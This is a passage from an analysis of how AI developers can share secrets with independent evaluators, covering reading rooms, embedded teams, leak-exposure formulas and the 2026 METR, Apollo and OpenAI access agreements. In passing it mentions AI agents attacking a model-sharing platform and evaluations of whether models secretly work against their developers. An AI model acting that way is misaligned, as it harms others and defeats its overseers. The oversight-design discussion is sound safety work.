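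| Oral briefing | Nothing, unless someone takes notes | Everything the speaker explained | Very little, though the overseer can ask follow-up questions |
| Sanitized summary | A document that leaves out the method | The findings | Whether the summary fits the model's behavior |
| Fixed written questions | Answers that the overseer can keep | Short facts, many of which rivals could guess | Whether the answers change over time or conflict with tests |
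| One cleared expert | A report of the expert's conclusions | The full method, but only in the expert's head | The expert can check the method, and the others rely on the expert |
| Embedded evaluators | Originals on the developer's computers | Much of what employees in similar jobs know | Records they choose themselves, and what staff tell them |

A reading room works best for diffuse material, such as training examples, which an overseer can study for a week without remembering enough to help a rival. It does little to protect a single page of training settings.

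An oral briefing avoids creating a document that could be stolen. But if the idea leaks later, the developer may be unable to show who knew it, and overseers who were misled may be unable to prove what they heard. A written list of the topics and attendees would help with both problems without recording the method.

Sanitized summaries and fixed questions teach overseers the least about the method. But even a refusal to answer can reveal something. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something gives away information by exclusion. Similarly, a developer that answers ten questions and declines the eleventh draws attention to the eleventh. Overseers can reduce this problem by asking every developer the same questions on the same dates, whether or not anything has changed.

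Sending one cleared expert to study the method exposes the fewest people to it. If terms last two years and the method stays valuable for five, an average of 3.5 people will learn it through a single seat, compared with 70 through a body of 20. But a careless or biased expert could mislead everyone else. Sending two experts who report separately would expose seven people and let the others notice disagreements.

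Readers of METR's review of AI research at Anthropic have to trust a conclusion that METR's researchers could test against internal evidence. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed many of the details from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining what caused the speedup would give "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

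Anthropic also withheld some information from METR. It gave the researchers code names for unreleased models, but not the ones its own staff use. Someone who overheard a METR researcher mention "Model 3" would find it harder to connect the remark with something heard from an Anthropic employee.

Embedded evaluators can verify the most because they can follow up on what they find. They also learn the most, including ideas they were not looking for. The number of people exposed depends heavily on how often the team changes. If an idea has a five-year shelf life, a team of six on two-year postings means 21 people are exposed over that time, while a new group of six every four months means 96. A developer that wants to limit leaks should therefore prefer returning evaluators, although people who stay for years may become reluctant to criticize their hosts.

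Developers could also let overseers' software read the sensitive material, so that no person would need to learn the method. An AI agent could search training records on the developer's own machines and report only a conclusion, and the developer could then delete the agent's working files. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI agents to investigate OpenAI's security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because there was too much material for people to read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For now, overseers would still need people to check the agents' conclusions, and some of those people would have to see the material.

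### Delay, divided topics and cooling-off periods

A developer can wait until an idea has lost some of its value before sharing it. If it waits D years, the idea has only S − D years of shelf life left, and the number of exposed persons becomes:

N + (N/T) × (S − D)

Suppose an oversight body has 20 seats with two-year terms, and an insight stays valuable for five years. Delaying briefings by two years reduces the number of people who learn the insight while it is still valuable from 70 to 50, and a four-year delay reduces it to 30. By then, however, the developer will probably have replaced the models that overseers needed to assess.

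Delaying overseers' access to records is more useful for checking past answers than for deciding whether a new model is safe. Before a release, the developer could answer fixed questions and put the full records in storage that it can't alter. Two years later, a few experts could compare the answers with the records. The experts would learn only methods that were at least two years old, and employees answering the questions would know that someone would eventually check their answers. This would not prevent harm during those two years, so overseers would still need immediate access when an answer could affect whether a model is safe to use.

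Dividing topics among overseers limits how many people know each idea. If four panels of five members each study a different part of the training recipe, an idea with a five-year shelf life reaches about 18 people instead of 70. The annual chance that someone leaks that idea falls from 13% to about 3%. The chance that at least one of the four ideas leaks is still 13%, but a leak would reveal only a quarter of the recipe.

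The drawback is that the topics depend on each other. A panel that studies safety tests may not know that another panel has learned of a training change that makes those tests unreliable. OpenAI has already divided some of this work among its evaluators. METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will check whether training encouraged this behavior and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it, two questions that would be hard to answer separately.

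A cooling-off period bars former overseers from joining a rival for a set time, much as a non-compete does for employees, and a California court might treat it as one. If the period is one year and an idea keeps its value for one year, none of the ten former overseers who know the idea can take it to a rival while it is valuable. If the idea keeps its value for five years, 40 of the 50 former overseers who know it can take it to a rival in that time.

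Cooling-off periods therefore work best for ideas that soon go out of date, for which the formula already gives few exposed people. For long-lived ideas, giving fewer people the full method works better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use cooling-off periods only at their highest level, for staff who move between compartments inside a company.

### What developers promised evaluators in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, AI companies came under pressure to let outsiders inspect their work. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent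 auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.

Trade secrets were a major subject of the negotiations that followed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies worried that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

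On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

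Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has close to an employee's access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

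On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of model behavior, and Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The table compares the pilot's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

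| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops and internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, within an agreed scope |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo can ask to talk to others |
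| Protected information | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

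Accounts differ on how Anthropic protects its model architecture. Reuters reports that it is off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes it as information that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from publications. The difference matters because architecture is often easy to remember. METR's staff can't take it with them if they never see it, but if Anthropic only removes it from their reports, six more people still know it.

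Redactions generally keep a secret from readers but not from the evaluators who wrote the report. Contracts can forbid evaluators to repeat what they learned, and some that AI companies already use bar them from publishing confidential information without consent, according to Reuters. But only terms that limit what evaluators learn, or where they work afterward, reduce the number of people who could take an idea to a rival. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a secure place to work on its premises.

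OpenAI's limits on conversations also reduce what evaluators learn by chance. If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

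Critics say these limits also keep evaluators from finding problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of OpenAI's evaluators can use its internal Slack, where staff message each other. Dr. Chen's story shows why a company might object, since a chat channel can contain a full training recipe unrelated to the evaluation. But Von Arx argues that conversations with employees reveal blind spots. An evaluator who sees only material chosen in advance is unlikely to find problems that the people choosing it overlooked.

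OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also promises evaluators access to sensitive material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this may include source code, training data and technical documents, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Its staff may be able to learn or estimate the scale of that training from these records. OpenAI left the scale out of its May disclosure about grading errors.

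Evaluators that have other business with AI companies create a further risk. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They were concerned about independence, but a consultancy also has many clients who could benefit from what its staff learn.

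### Keeping secrets inside an oversight body

METR uses some of the methods that RAND recommends for developers with its own staff. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal code name such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New employees practice answering sensitive questions in realistic conversations. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, and warns staff about easy mistakes such as putting a secret in the name of a calendar event that appears on a screen outside the meeting room.

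These rules mainly reduce accidental leaks and the number of people who know each secret. METR's published summary does not describe a cooling-off period for employees who leave. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against staff working with two companies at once would force it to keep separate teams. Even then, its managers might have to know something about both companies.

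Oversight bodies are also targets for theft. In August 2026, METR reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. A more successful attack on an organization that evaluates several developers could expose secrets those developers have kept from each other.
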